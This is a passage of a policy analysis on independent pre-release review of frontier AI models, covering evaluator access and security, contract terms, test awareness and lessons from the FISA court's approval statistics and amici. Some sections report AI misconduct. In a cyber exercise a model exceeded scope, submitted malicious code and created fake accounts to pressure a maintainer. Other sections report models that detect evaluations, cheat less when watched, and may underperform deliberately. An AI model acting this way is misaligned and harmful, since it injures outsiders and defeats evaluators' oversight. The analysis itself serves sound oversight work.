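Reviewers could get round the time limit by starting long before the release. The evaluator Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders should work inside the company with the same access as employees. It cites the Hugging Face break-in, which happened too early in development for a test of the finished model to catch, and adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Apollo has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to benefit if the idea is adopted.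 Still, an embedded reviewer could get to know the company's records and staff over many months and keep the 30 days for testing the model.

### Protecting the model from its reviewers

Each reviewer with deep access adds another account that a thief could steal. The most detailed study of these risks is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It drew on three online workshops and on 39 experts from companies, evaluators, government and civil society. Google supported the project. The study covers private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators, so a public review body would have to adapt its advice.

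Hurel and colleagues list seven risks and rate each one for each kind of access. An intruder might steal the model, learn enough to rebuild it, tamper with it or bypass its safeguards. Someone might expose sensitive material by accident, lose control of a password, or keep access after the work has ended. The study found that permission to alter the model is the most dangerous kind of access, because an intruder could use it to remove safeguards or plant a backdoor.

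Test results are among the safest things to share overall, but Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of accidental exposure as high. This rating is particularly important for a closed body, which may never hold a copy of the model but will always hold the test record. The ratings are expert judgements, and few of the study's real examples involve evaluators. The closest example is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the whole model soon appeared on a file-sharing network.

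Most of the proposed protections are familiar from other security work. Reviewers would use hardware keys to log in to a secure environment that blocks file exports. The developer and the evaluator would agree on staff screening, logging and review of each session, and accounts that expire automatically. Contracts would require evaluators to destroy data afterwards and report any breach. Charnock and colleagues add supervised reading rooms at the developer's offices. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea of a "clean team" from company mergers, a small group that sees the most sensitive material and stays out of any decision where it would give them a conflict of interest. A body that reviews rival developers would need something similar to keep one company's secrets from reaching another.

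Technology may eventually let a developer and an evaluator run an evaluation without revealing the model or the test to each other. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) have tried out one such method, but according to Brundage and colleagues, they have so far used it only on small systems outside production.

The RUSI study recommends that developers and evaluators first adopt common terms for levels of access, perhaps the three from Charnock and colleagues. They would then agree on standards for granting, monitoring and withdrawing access, and correct the risk ratings as they collected evidence from real incidents.

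Such standards need care. For example, a developer can use session logs to catch a thief, but it can also read the reviewer's prompts in them and train its next model on the test. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the developer cannot observe. A closed body could get most of the security and most of the secrecy by keeping the full logs itself and sending the developer only automatic security alerts, such as a warning that someone has tried to copy a large file. The developer's security staff could ask for more if they suspected a breach.

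The RUSI study concentrates on what people might do with a model and largely sets aside what the model might do by itself. AISI saw a model act this way in the summer of 2026, when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on an exercise much like the five-machine network, with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. AISI (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

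AISI found that the incident caused no real-world harm, and it has since strengthened its test environment and monitoring. Its cyber tests no longer include internet access as standard. A closed body should do the same, although the missing safeguards and live connection made the test more informative as well as more dangerous. A model may also detect that the internet is missing or fake.

### Contract terms that decide independence

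Congress could give a review body a legal right to all this access. Without one, evaluators have to negotiate it with developers. Brundage and colleagues say the contracts are usually custom-written and rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

#### Time

Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues find that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. The 30 days in the American order contain about 21 working days, so a developer would have to give evaluators access for nearly the whole period to meet the European minimum.

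The developer may also keep changing the model while the evaluator works. A good contract would start the evaluation period when the evaluator's tools are running, rather than when the developer sends a password. It would also extend the period if the developer replaced the model with a significantly different version.

#### Payment

An evaluator that takes no fee from a developer may still need the developer's goodwill to see its next model, and losing that access could end the evaluator's work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to observe a waiting period when staff move between developers and auditors. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit. Multi-year access agreements, like those proposed for an industry body, would reduce the dependence on goodwill.

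#### Editing and delay

METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. OpenAI may have changed nothing of substance, but readers could not tell. The disclosure was valuable for that reason, and every evaluator should have to make a similar one.

Developers have good reasons to see a draft, since it may contain a trade secret or a factual mistake. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. A contract could give the developer ten working days to list errors and request redactions, giving a reason for each. An independent mediator would settle disagreements quickly. If the developer did not reply in time, the evaluator could publish.

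Two cases from 2026 had better results. After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on the same day, as the outside evaluators and OpenAI had done after the Hugging Face break-in. Readers could therefore compare the evaluator's account with the developer's. In both cases, though, the models had already affected outsiders, so the incidents would have been hard to keep quiet. They are weaker evidence of what happens when an evaluator finds something alarming in a routine test and nobody else knows about it.

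#### Reporting to an authority

The contract terms in the RUSI study would require evaluators to tell the developer about a dangerous capability within a set number of hours, but would not give them a right to tell the government. If the developer released the model anyway, an evaluator might have to choose between breaking the contract and staying silent.

Brundage and colleagues envisage regulators receiving the full report in some cases. The contract should allow this by naming an authority with suitable clearances and exempting reports to it from the duty of confidentiality. It should also forbid the developer from cutting off access in response to such a report. Refusing access should have consequences too. Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company withholds something without good reason, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. If a developer withheld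 the transcripts of its 20 failed runs, for example, the reviewer would not count those failures in the model's favour.

### When the model recognises the test

A reviewer with full access and a fair contract can still get the wrong answer if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. An alignment evaluation examines how a model chooses to behave rather than what it can do.

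Other companies' models are also getting better at recognising tests. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from companies, government, charities and universities about how AI systems may become harder to audit before release and to monitor afterwards.

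A model can suspect it is being tested and still behave normally. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to measure how often the suspicion affects behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states went through audit transcripts, and a judge scored whether awareness of the test had shaped a real choice. The judge found that it had in 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much.

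In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs without that statement and 7 per cent with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used a single task for the comparison and calls the results very tentative.

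Even so, the figures illustrate how badly a test could mislead. A model might recognise 96 per cent of tests and cheat in only 7 per cent of those, but cheat in 34 per cent of ordinary tasks. A reviewer would then measure a cheating rate of about 8 per cent (0.96 × 7 + 0.04 × 34), less than a quarter of the rate in ordinary tasks. Running the test 2,000 times instead of 20 would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure.

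A model that recognizes a capability test can also distort the result by failing on purpose, and fine-tuning is one of the better checks for that. In alignment tests, access to activations may help a reviewer detect that the model suspected it was being tested, even if it never wrote this down. The reviewer would still have to work out what the model would have done without that suspicion.

Conversely, a developer might dismiss bad behaviour in a test because the model believed that nothing was real. After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI's researchers investigated this by rerunning the exercise in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would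 harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves much less weight.

This matters more when the result is secret, because nobody outside can vary the test to check it. After a public test, any researcher can reword the prompts, remove the clues and see whether the result changes. Working outside Anthropic, peralice found the effect in Fable 5.2 by adding one sentence. If the only cleared team in a secret test had named the five machines "target-1" to "target-5", the model might guess that it was in an exercise and hold back, and the official deciding on the release would receive a clean result with no sign that anything was wrong.

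A closed body should therefore treat a clean result as provisional until a second cleared team has tried to overturn it. That team should write its own test and run it on the same version of the model, which the developer would have to keep available after newer versions replace it. Both teams should record how often the model's output showed signs of test awareness, and the body could safely publish that figure with the result. If there is no time for a second team, the published finding should state that one team looked for the ability and did not find it, and should include that team's figure for test awareness.

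## Measuring whether the reviewer defers to the applicant

A second team can check the first only if each forms its own view of the model. A reviewer defers when it accepts the applicant's judgement instead of forming its own. That is sometimes sensible, because a developer knows its model better than any reviewer does, but people outside a closed review can't easily tell when it has happened. Critics of the FISA court have faced this problem for decades, and most have tried to solve it by counting the applications the court refuses.

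### From draft to ruling

The fullest public account of the court's procedure comes from letters its then presiding judge sent to the Senate Judiciary Committee (Walton, 2013). A routine application takes about a week.

1. Justice Department lawyers send the court a draft at least seven days before they want a ruling. It is nearly final but lacks the signatures of senior officials that the statute requires.
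2. A lawyer on the court's staff checks the draft against the statute, often telephones the department with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge that lists any weaknesses.
3. One of the court's eleven judges, who take turns on duty for a week, reads both documents and forms a preliminary view. The judge may be ready to approve, or may want more facts, extra conditions or a hearing.
4. The staff lawyer tells the department what the judge thinks. The department can then add information, change the request, ask for a hearing, press on unchanged or give up.
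5. If it goes ahead, the department files a signed final version. The judge approves it, rewrites the order or refuses it with written reasons.

Most refusals go unrecorded because the staff lawyer tells the department the judge's view before it files the final, signed application. A department that knows the judge will say no has little reason to file. If it gives up, the judge never issues a refusal, and the Attorney General's yearly report to Congress omits the case because it counts only final applications. The report can also miss partial refusals. If the department wants to tap two phones and the judge thinks the evidence supports only one, the department deletes the second phone, the judge signs, and the report shows an approval without changes.

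Since 2015 the courts have had to publish their own count, which includes much of this. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts records a denial when the government abandons a draft after learning that the court would not grant it, and a modification when the court's assessment changes the proposed order, even before the final filing. But the courts still record no modification if the department adds facts to persuade a doubtful judge and leaves the proposed order unchanged. They would also seem to record neither a denial nor a modification if the department drops a draft after awkward questions from the staff, before anyone has told it that the judge will refuse.

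### Two counts of the same cases

For most of the court's history, the public had only the Attorney General's count, which showed almost no refusals. The court granted all 839 applications made in 1996 unchanged (Department of Justice, 1997). In 2002 it modified two of 1,228, and the government appealed both changes (Department of Justice, 2003). From 1979 to 2012 the judges turned down 11 of 33,900 requests.

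For 2013 the Department of Justice again reported no denials among 1,655 applications. But Walton began counting changes that year, and found that 24.4 per cent of the matters submitted from July to September ended with substantive changes to the government's information or the powers it received because of the court's questions or actions. The two figures are compatible because most of these changes came before the final filing.

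The courts' count made refusals look much more common. In 2017 the court denied 26 applications in full and 50 in part, out of 1,614. The Washington Times (2018) called this a record, but its comparison with 21 rejections in the roughly 40 years before is exaggerated because the earlier total mixes two counting methods. Based on figures in emptywheel's *The FISA Court Accepted 9% Fewer Combined Applications Last Year* (2018), a post on a national security blog, at least eight of the 21 date from 2016, when the broader count was already in use. Refusals still rose from 2016 to 2017. Among applications that combined surveillance with a search, the court refused 18 outright, up from 8, and approved 70 per cent unchanged, down from 79.

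The table gives the courts' figures for the latest two years. It covers only electronic surveillance and physical searches, so that the years are comparable.

| Outcome | 2024 | Share | 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granted as proposed | 228 | 74% | 157 | 61% |
| Modified | 64 | 21% | 82 | 32% |
| Denied in part | 15 | 5% | 15 | 6% |
| Denied in full | 0 | 0% | 3 | 1% |
| Total decided | 307 | | 257 | |

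The 2025 figures appear in a letter to Congress from the Department of Justice (2026), which quotes the courts' report alongside the department's own numbers. The four outcomes add up to the 257 applications the court received. The letter also mentions a 2025 decision on one application left over from 2024. The courts' 2024 report also shows one case undecided at the end of that year, so the leftover case is probably not among the 257.

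The department counted 254 final applications for 2025, three fewer than the courts' total. The courts denied three applications in full, which would explain the difference if the department never filed final versions of the refused drafts. The department reports that the court modified only eight orders among the 250 final applications for electronic surveillance, or about 3 per cent, against 32 per cent in the courts' broader count. The gap is even wider for business records, though the department made only three such requests in 2025. The courts counted all three as modified, while the department counted none.

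Judge James Boasberg, another former presiding judge, gave a third figure at a conference on 30 March 2026. He said that agencies have to modify about 20 per cent of applications before the court approves them (Swift, 2026, *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies*). That is close to the 2024 figure but too low for 2025, when the court modified 32 per cent and denied part of another 6 per cent. Boasberg was probably using older figures, because he left the court in 2021 and spoke a month before the date on the department's letter.

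It is hard to tell whether the court became tougher in 2025. If applications were independent, a rise from 21 to 32 per cent would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. But applications resemble one another, so a judge who attached a new reporting duty to one common technique could alter dozens of orders at once.

### The rubber-stamp dispute

Clarke's *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* argues that the court's old approval rate proves very little. It quotes critics who took the rate as evidence that the court was failing. The legal scholar Theodore Ruger called the government's success rate "unparalleled in any other American court", and Laura Donohue told the Senate that it raised a serious question about whether the court was performing its intended function.

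Clarke's explanation is that agencies choose to file the applications they expect to win. An application takes time, and a bad one embarrasses lawyers who will face the same judges again. After tens of thousands of applications, the department can usually predict the result, and in doubtful cases the judge's preliminary view removes the doubt.

Suppose an agency wants to monitor 1,000 people and has good enough evidence against 700 of them. If the judge is strict, the agency files only those 700 applications, because it knows the other 300 would be refused. If the judge approves everything, it files all 1,000. Both judges have an approval rate of 100 per cent, because the strict judge's effect is on the 300 weak applications that are never filed, and nobody outside the agency hears of those.

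Clarke tests the idea on other one-sided proceedings. Judges approved 99.93 per cent of 50,419 requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps between 1968 and 2012, and 760 of 763 requests for delayed-notice search warrants in one year. emptywheel's *Confirmed the FISA Court Is Less of a Rubber Stamp* (2017) likewise puts the refusal rate for ordinary wiretaps at 0.06 per cent. So Ruger was wrong to think the FISA court unusual. James Carr, a former judge of the court, defended its approval rate as a result of the low standard of proof. Clarke rejects this defence because requests that have to meet a higher standard don't fail more often.

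This is weak evidence that the court does not defer, because judges who hear only one side might all defer. Clarke acknowledges that ordinary wiretaps also face a later check, since prosecutors usually use the recordings at trial, where the defendant can challenge them. Material from intelligence surveillance is seldom used at trial.

Self-screening also makes changes in the figures hard to interpret. emptywheel suggests that the rise in modifications in 2017 might reflect new techniques such as hacking, and that outright refusals rose because agencies tried to watch people the judges did not accept as foreign agents. A stricter court would also have produced both increases. Total applications fell from 1,614 in 2017 to 352 in 2024, perhaps because agencies screened their requests more strictly, had fewer targets or turned to other powers.

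The court's defenders prefer the modification rate. Senator Dianne Feinstein took Walton's 24.4 per cent as proof that the court was no rubber stamp, according to Vote Smart's *FISA Court*. Boasberg said judges ask, for example, how the government knows that the target, and not his wife, will be using a computer. Questions like that could protect an innocent person. But the courts' definition counts a new reporting duty the same as a change of target, so a judge who added one standard reporting clause to every order would have a modification rate of 100 per cent. An applicant could also push the rate up by asking for 120 days when it needed only 90. The law professor Stephen Vladeck told CIO that Walton's data were "practically useless" without a better sense of what the court was changing, and Walton conceded that deciding what counts as substantial could be a judgement call.

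Neither rate helps much unless somebody knows which applications should have been refused. A reviewer that refuses two applications in 100 has an approval rate of 98 per cent whether those two were the only unsound ones, in which case it made no mistakes, or there were eight more that it wrongly approved.

### The phone-records rulings

A stronger test is to compare a secret ruling with a later one from an open court that has heard both sides. The best example concerns the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

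The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001, which let the FBI ask the FISA court for orders to produce business records and other "tangible things". As later amended, it required reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant to an authorised investigation other than a "threat assessment", in which agents look for possible threats without starting from a particular fact.

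On 24 May 2006 the court first approved using this power to collect call records in bulk. Every day, phone companies had to send the NSA details of their customers' calls, including the numbers, times and durations but not what anybody said. Analysts could start a search only from a number they reasonably suspected of terrorist links, but they could then follow its contacts outwards for three steps. If every number had been in touch with 100 others, three steps would reach about a million (100³).

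Each order lasted 90 days, and the court had renewed the programme 41 times by February 2015, according to the Second Circuit appeals court's ruling in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015). According to Walton's letter, these applications received a "more exacting" review than usual, and both the staff lawyer and the judge spent more time on them. Congress extended Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, but many members did not know about the programme. In 2010, members could read a classified paper about it in a secure room, without their staff. In 2011, the House Intelligence Committee did not share its paper with other members.

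The public learned of the programme on 5 June 2013, when *The Guardian* published an order leaked by Edward Snowden, a former government contractor. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a Verizon customer, sued six days later. *2nd Circuit Rules Phone Dragnet Exceeds Section 215* (emptywheel, 2015) quotes the appeals judges' observation that the people affected had found out "only because of an unprecedented leak of classified information".

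The FISA court kept approving the programme after the leak. Papers in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *FISCR 18-01 Amicus Appendix* (2018) show that Judge Claire Eagan renewed it on 19 July 2013 and explained her reasons in an opinion that August, and that the court renewed it again after an application in October. Opinions declassified after the leak also found no violation of the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Constitutional Challenges to NSA Collection Activities*.

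Open courts disagreed with one another at first. In December 2013 Judge William Pauley in New York held that the programme was lawful, 11 days after Judge Richard Leon in Washington had ruled the other way (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *ACLU v. Clapper* summarises both). PCLOB's majority sided against the programme in January 2014. On 7 May 2015 the Second Circuit reversed Pauley and held that Section 215 did not authorise it.

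The appeals judges thought the government had read the word "relevant" too broadly. It was storing the records in case some future investigation needed them, so they were not relevant to any existing investigation. Congress had excluded even threat assessments, which start from some reason to inquire, whereas the NSA collected the records before anyone had a question. The government's argument would also have allowed it to collect everyone's financial and medical records. The judges refused to treat the 2010 and 2011 extensions as approval by Congress, because so few members had understood the programme. They left the constitutional question open and did not order an immediate halt.

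How badly this reflects on the FISA court depends on why the two courts disagreed. The Second Circuit suggested in a footnote that part of the reason might be that it had heard both sides. Sack (2015), in *ACLU, et al. v. Clapper, et al*, a separate opinion by one of the three judges, drew a comparison with the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government tried to stop *The New York Times* from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Both sides took part in a secret hearing in that case, and the trial judge seemed to favour the government until the newspaper's lawyers cross-examined the government's witnesses there about what harm publication would do.

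But Pauley had also heard both sides, and he agreed with the FISA court, so that court's reading of the statute was at least arguable. The original approval and 41 renewals were not 42 independent judgements, because the court keeps the staff analysis and the judge's notes from each application for the next judge to use. This saves work and preserves a record of past problems, but it also makes a mistake easier to repeat.

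Eagan renewed the programme in July 2013, during the three months for which Walton reported changes to 24.4 per cent of matters. An appeals court later found the programme unlawful. A reviewer can therefore correct many details and still accept the applicant's central claim.

The comparison can't supply an error rate, because rulings reach an open court only after a leak or declassification, and the rulings that do are likely to be the most controversial. The FISA court has also rejected the government's position on its own, for example over a surveillance technique in January 2025 (ODNI) and part of a Section 702 certification a few weeks later (Intelligence Community News). The test is slow, too. Nearly nine years passed between the first phone-records order and the appeals ruling.

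### What an AI review body should record

An AI review body could learn about its mistakes sooner. If it reports that a model can't cross the five-machine network, customers could prove it wrong within a month of release by getting the model across. To find out whether deference caused the mistake, somebody would need to know what the reviewers thought before the developer tried to persuade them. The FISA court keeps staff analyses and judges' notes, which is a good start, but Walton mentions this only as a help with renewals. An AI body should design its records from the beginning so that they can be used to measure deference.

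#### Draft findings

Reviewers should write down and date their own estimate before they read the developer's conclusion. If their estimate is *r*, the developer's figure is *d* and the final report's figure is *f*, the ratio (*f* − *r*) ÷ (*d* − *r*) shows how far they moved towards the developer. It is 0 if they kept their own estimate and 1 if they adopted the developer's figure. For example, if the reviewers first put the model's success rate at 35 per cent, the developer claims 5 per cent and the final report gives 11 per cent, the ratio is (11 − 35) ÷ (5 − 35), or 0.8.

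A high ratio may have an innocent explanation, such as the developer showing the reviewers that a tester had left the password in a readable file. The record should therefore give the reason for each move and distinguish new evidence, which the reviewers could check, from argument alone. If reviewers regularly move most of the way to the developer's figure without new evidence, they are probably deferring.

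#### Changes and withdrawals

The body should start counting at the first contact. Under the 2026 executive order, that would include a developer's question about whether its model is covered, and any request the developer later withdrew. If the body counted only final filings, its statistics would leave out these earlier exchanges, as the Attorney General's do.

The review body should also log who proposed each change to a finding or release plan, and grade the change on a scale fixed in advance. A correction to the wording might be grade one, a new reporting duty grade two, a limit on who may use the model grade three, and a delay or refusal grade four. Outsiders could then see whether a 30 per cent modification rate reflected mainly minor changes, which would partly answer Vladeck's objection.

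#### Reversals

Complaints will give the body a biased picture of its errors. The target of secret surveillance rarely learns of an approval and so can't appeal, while the government can appeal when it loses, as it did in 2002. Similarly, a developer will protest against a false positive, but nobody will protest against a false negative until someone discovers the missed ability or uses it to do harm.

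The body should therefore revisit every decision on fixed dates, perhaps six and twelve months later, and record errors in both directions. Better prompts and tools may later reveal an ability that no reviewer could have found at the time, so the body should judge each finding by the evidence then available. Wrongful restrictions will be harder to detect, because fewer people can test a model that the body has kept off the market.

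#### Blind re-review

Some errors will never be discovered unless someone looks for them, so the body should also pick past findings at random and have a second cleared team judge them again. This team would see the test design and the transcripts, but not the first team's finding, the developer's conclusion or the final decision. The FISA court does the opposite by handing each judge the previous judge's notes. Both teams would judge the same evidence, which would not be the case if the second team wrote its own test.

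There are too few frontier models for re-reviews of whole cases to reveal much. The body would do better to sample individual findings at random, such as whether a particular run succeeded or whether a failure came from a safety filter. If the second team re-examined 60 findings and agreed every time, the true rate of disagreement would be at most about 5 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence, treating the findings as independent). Findings about the same model are not fully independent, so the upper limit would be somewhat higher. The body could add extra cases in which the first team had moved far towards the developer's position, as long as it reported them separately from the random sample.

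Two teams with the same training may still reach the same wrong answer. To detect this, the body could plant known errors in the record, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to test their screeners. A cleared official outside the team might add a transcript in which the model succeeds only because of the readable password, or relabel a blocked run as a failed one. Reviewers would know that the record might contain planted errors but not where, and the official would remove the errors before anyone acted on the finding. The share of planted errors that reviewers caught would measure how closely they read the developer's evidence, and the body could publish that figure without revealing anything about a real model.

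## Appointing someone to argue the other side

Planted errors test how carefully reviewers read the evidence they are given, but they cannot reveal arguments that nobody has made. Missing arguments are the main weakness of a one-sided proceeding.

Suppose a developer reports that its model failed all 20 runs of the five-machine test, that its testers used their best prompts and that an outside firm read every transcript. A diligent reviewer checks these claims and finds them all true. But in many runs the model was still making progress when the two-hour limit stopped it, and with six hours it would have reached the fifth machine in four runs out of ten. The developer chose what its report covered, and nobody in the review had a reason to ask about the time limit.

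Judges have the same difficulty with law. A judge can read every case the government cites and never think of the interpretation an opponent would have offered. If the judge approves the request, nobody appeals, so mistakes in the government's favour tend to last longer than mistakes against it. Goitein (2026) made this argument to the Senate Judiciary Committee on behalf of the Brennan Center, in *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*. Her example is the phone-records programme, which the FISA court kept approving. Three ordinary courts later found the programme unlawful, the last being the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals in 2020.

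The court has also ruled in a case with a real opponent, a company that used its right to contest an order to help with Section 702 surveillance. The FISA court held that the law did not cover that type of business, which *The New York Times* identified as a data centre for cloud computing. The government then had to ask Congress for a wider definition, which it got in 2024. The company knew about the order and could pay lawyers to fight it, but the people whose messages the agencies collect seldom know about the surveillance.

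### How the 2015 scheme works

In the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, Congress tried to give the government an opponent before the FISA court. The presiding judges of the FISA court and of the court that reviews its decisions jointly choose a panel of at least five people who can serve as amici (Congressional Research Service, 2024). A judge must appoint an amicus when a case raises what the court considers a novel or significant interpretation of law, unless the judge finds an appointment inappropriate. In any other case, the judge may appoint one.

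The weak point is that the judge decides whether a question is novel before hearing from the person best placed to say so. If the government's interpretation seems obvious, the judge will not see the question as novel and will not appoint anyone to explain why it is.

An amicus assists the court and has no client. Under the statute, an amicus can provide arguments for privacy and civil liberties as well as technical information, but does not have to oppose the government. An amicus can see the application, relevant precedents and anything else the judge considers relevant. Goitein argues that amici still see too little of the underlying material and take part in too few important cases. Amici also cannot appeal, so the case ends if the court rules for the government and does not itself refer a legal question to the review court.

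The scheme allows for technical expertise. In a case decided in March 2020 about what counts as a "facility" that the government may put under surveillance, the judge heard from two amici. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they were David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, and Ben Johnson, a former NSA computer scientist. The judge approved the surveillance.

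### What Congress changed in 2024

Since April 2024 the court has had to appoint at least one amicus whenever it reviews a Section 702 certification or its procedures, unless it finds that this would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. The judge must then rule within 60 days of the government's filing or of the appointment, whichever comes first, but can extend the deadline in extraordinary circumstances.

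PCLOB staff found that the court appointed amici for every certification filing from the law's passage through the 2025 renewal. It made two such appointments in 2024 and one in 2025. These figures exclude amici in ordinary surveillance cases.

| Filing under review | Amici appointed | Ruling | Days between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised Section 702 rules | 23 July 2024 | 17 September 2024 | 56 | Approved |
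| New counternarcotics certification | 19 December 2024 | 20 February 2025 | 63 | Rules partly rejected |
| Yearly renewal | 21 January 2025 | 18 March 2025 | 56 | Approved |

Congress also limited the amici to the specific issues that the court identifies. The court must now, as far as practicable, appoint people with expertise in both civil liberties and intelligence collection, whereas the 2015 law accepted expertise in either.

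Goitein wants Congress to repeal both restrictions. She argues that the first defeats the purpose of having amici, who are most useful when they notice something the judge has missed. She thinks the second favours former officials, because few other people have worked in intelligence collection. Kris and Johnson had both worked for the government, so the court was choosing such people before the law encouraged it. Former officials know how agencies work and what to ask, but they may share the agencies' assumptions.

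The PCLOB staff report of April 2026 is much more favourable. It concludes that the court and the government consider the amici's positions carefully, "frequently crediting their arguments and incorporating their concerns". Its main example is a limit on sharing Americans' information when the NSA vets foreign travellers.

The two accounts are compatible. Goitein is mostly concerned with what amici are unable to say, and PCLOB with how the court treats what they do say. A judge may listen closely to an amicus on two questions and never hear about a third. But one example is not enough to support the staff's word "frequently", and the rulings of 2024 and 2025 provide only some of the evidence.

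### Whether amici change the outcome

#### Search rules and travel vetting, 2024

According to ODNI, the court asked the amici two questions about the revised rules of July 2024. The first was whether a new statutory ban on FBI searches made solely to find evidence of a crime covered material that agencies had collected under certifications from before 2024. The court held that it did not. This made no immediate difference, because the FBI's proposed rules applied the ban to all the material.

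The second question was whether the NSA's rules for vetting travellers complied with the surveillance law and the Fourth Amendment. The court held that they did and approved them. ODNI's account includes the court's answers but not the amici's positions, so readers cannot tell from it whether the amici won or lost on either question.

The government had already withdrawn a broader vetting plan from its 2021 certifications after the court raised constitutional concerns, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In 2023 the court heard from amici on a narrower version, which excluded people the NSA knew or should have known were in the United States, and approved it. The biggest concession in this history therefore seems to have followed the judges' own questions.

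#### The counternarcotics certification, 2025

On 20 February 2025 the court rejected part of the government's first Section 702 certification aimed mainly at drug trafficking, because its rules lacked the "necessary" standard described earlier. The court approved the corrected rules on 9 April.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), issued in March for the yearly renewal, explains why the court rejected these rules after approving similar ones for other certifications. The new targets did not need a connection to a foreign government or terrorist group. So the agencies were likely to collect more of Americans' messages, and more evidence of ordinary drug crime, which the NSA and the CIA could pass to the police.

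Two amici, Amy Jeffress and Winston Kirby Mayo, took part in the counternarcotics case. PCLOB staff say that amici warned that travel vetting would expose a greater volume of Americans' information. That concern is close to the court's reasoning, but a different argument, about the word "necessary", decided the case. ODNI attributes that argument to the court and does not mention the amici, so it is unclear who first raised it.

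The same case produced the limit on sharing that PCLOB's staff credit to the amici. Previously, the NSA could share an American's information after a vetting search if it contained significant foreign intelligence. Under the new rule, that intelligence must also be necessary to protect against terrorism or drug trafficking. The court confirmed the change in its March opinion, but noted that the NSA had reported never sharing any American's information under this provision, so the new limit had little practical effect at the time.

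The dates also make it hard to credit the amici alone for the narrower rule. PCLOB places their warning in 2025, and the government included the rule in a filing on 17 January that year. If both dates are right, officials responded in under three weeks. That is possible, but in its memorandum the government explained the change as matching two existing categories of intelligence.

The change may not have been an improvement. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* says it "may be overkill". Suppose intelligence files connect a traveller to an American drug smuggler whose name has no significant intelligence value. Should the NSA keep that name from border officials? The post acknowledges that secrecy leaves outsiders with too few facts to settle the question.

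Jeffress and Mayo also served in the yearly renewal, where they agreed with the government on important points. They told the court that its reasons for approving the 2024 rules applied "with equal force" to the new ones, and they had no statutory objection to the latest revisions. They could have filed a further brief on what the February ruling meant for the renewal, but neither they nor the government did. They may have been right, but appointing an amicus does not guarantee that a judge will hear the strongest case against the government.

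#### The refused surveillance technique, 2025

According to ODNI, the court also rejected the government's interpretation of the statute in January 2025, when it refused the surveillance technique mentioned earlier. The judge therefore did not simply defer to the government. But outsiders cannot tell from the refusal alone whether an amicus persuaded the judge or the judge would have refused anyway.

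An older case provides better evidence that amici can change an outcome when the judge asks them about the right issue. In October 2018 the FISA Court rejected the FBI's rules for searching Section 702 material for Americans' communications. Amici had proposed that agents write down their reasons before reading the results of such a search. The judge adopted the idea, and the review court upheld the ruling in 2019. Later cases are harder to interpret because their published summaries rarely show who made the winning argument.

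### Proposals for a stronger opponent

The best-known reform is an amendment that Senators Mike Lee and Patrick Leahy proposed in 2020, now called Lee-Welch. The Senate adopted it by 77 votes to 19, but the bill it was attached to never became law. The amendment, which Goitein supports, would bring amici into more of the important cases, including those that involve political candidates, religious groups or the press. It would give them the material they need, including any evidence the government holds that favours the target, and let them ask the FISA court to send a legal question to the review court.

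That last power is a compromise. The Congressional Research Service explains that a person who appeals to a federal court must normally have suffered a concrete injury, which an amicus has not. Even a right to petition for review might raise constitutional problems if the courts could not refuse.

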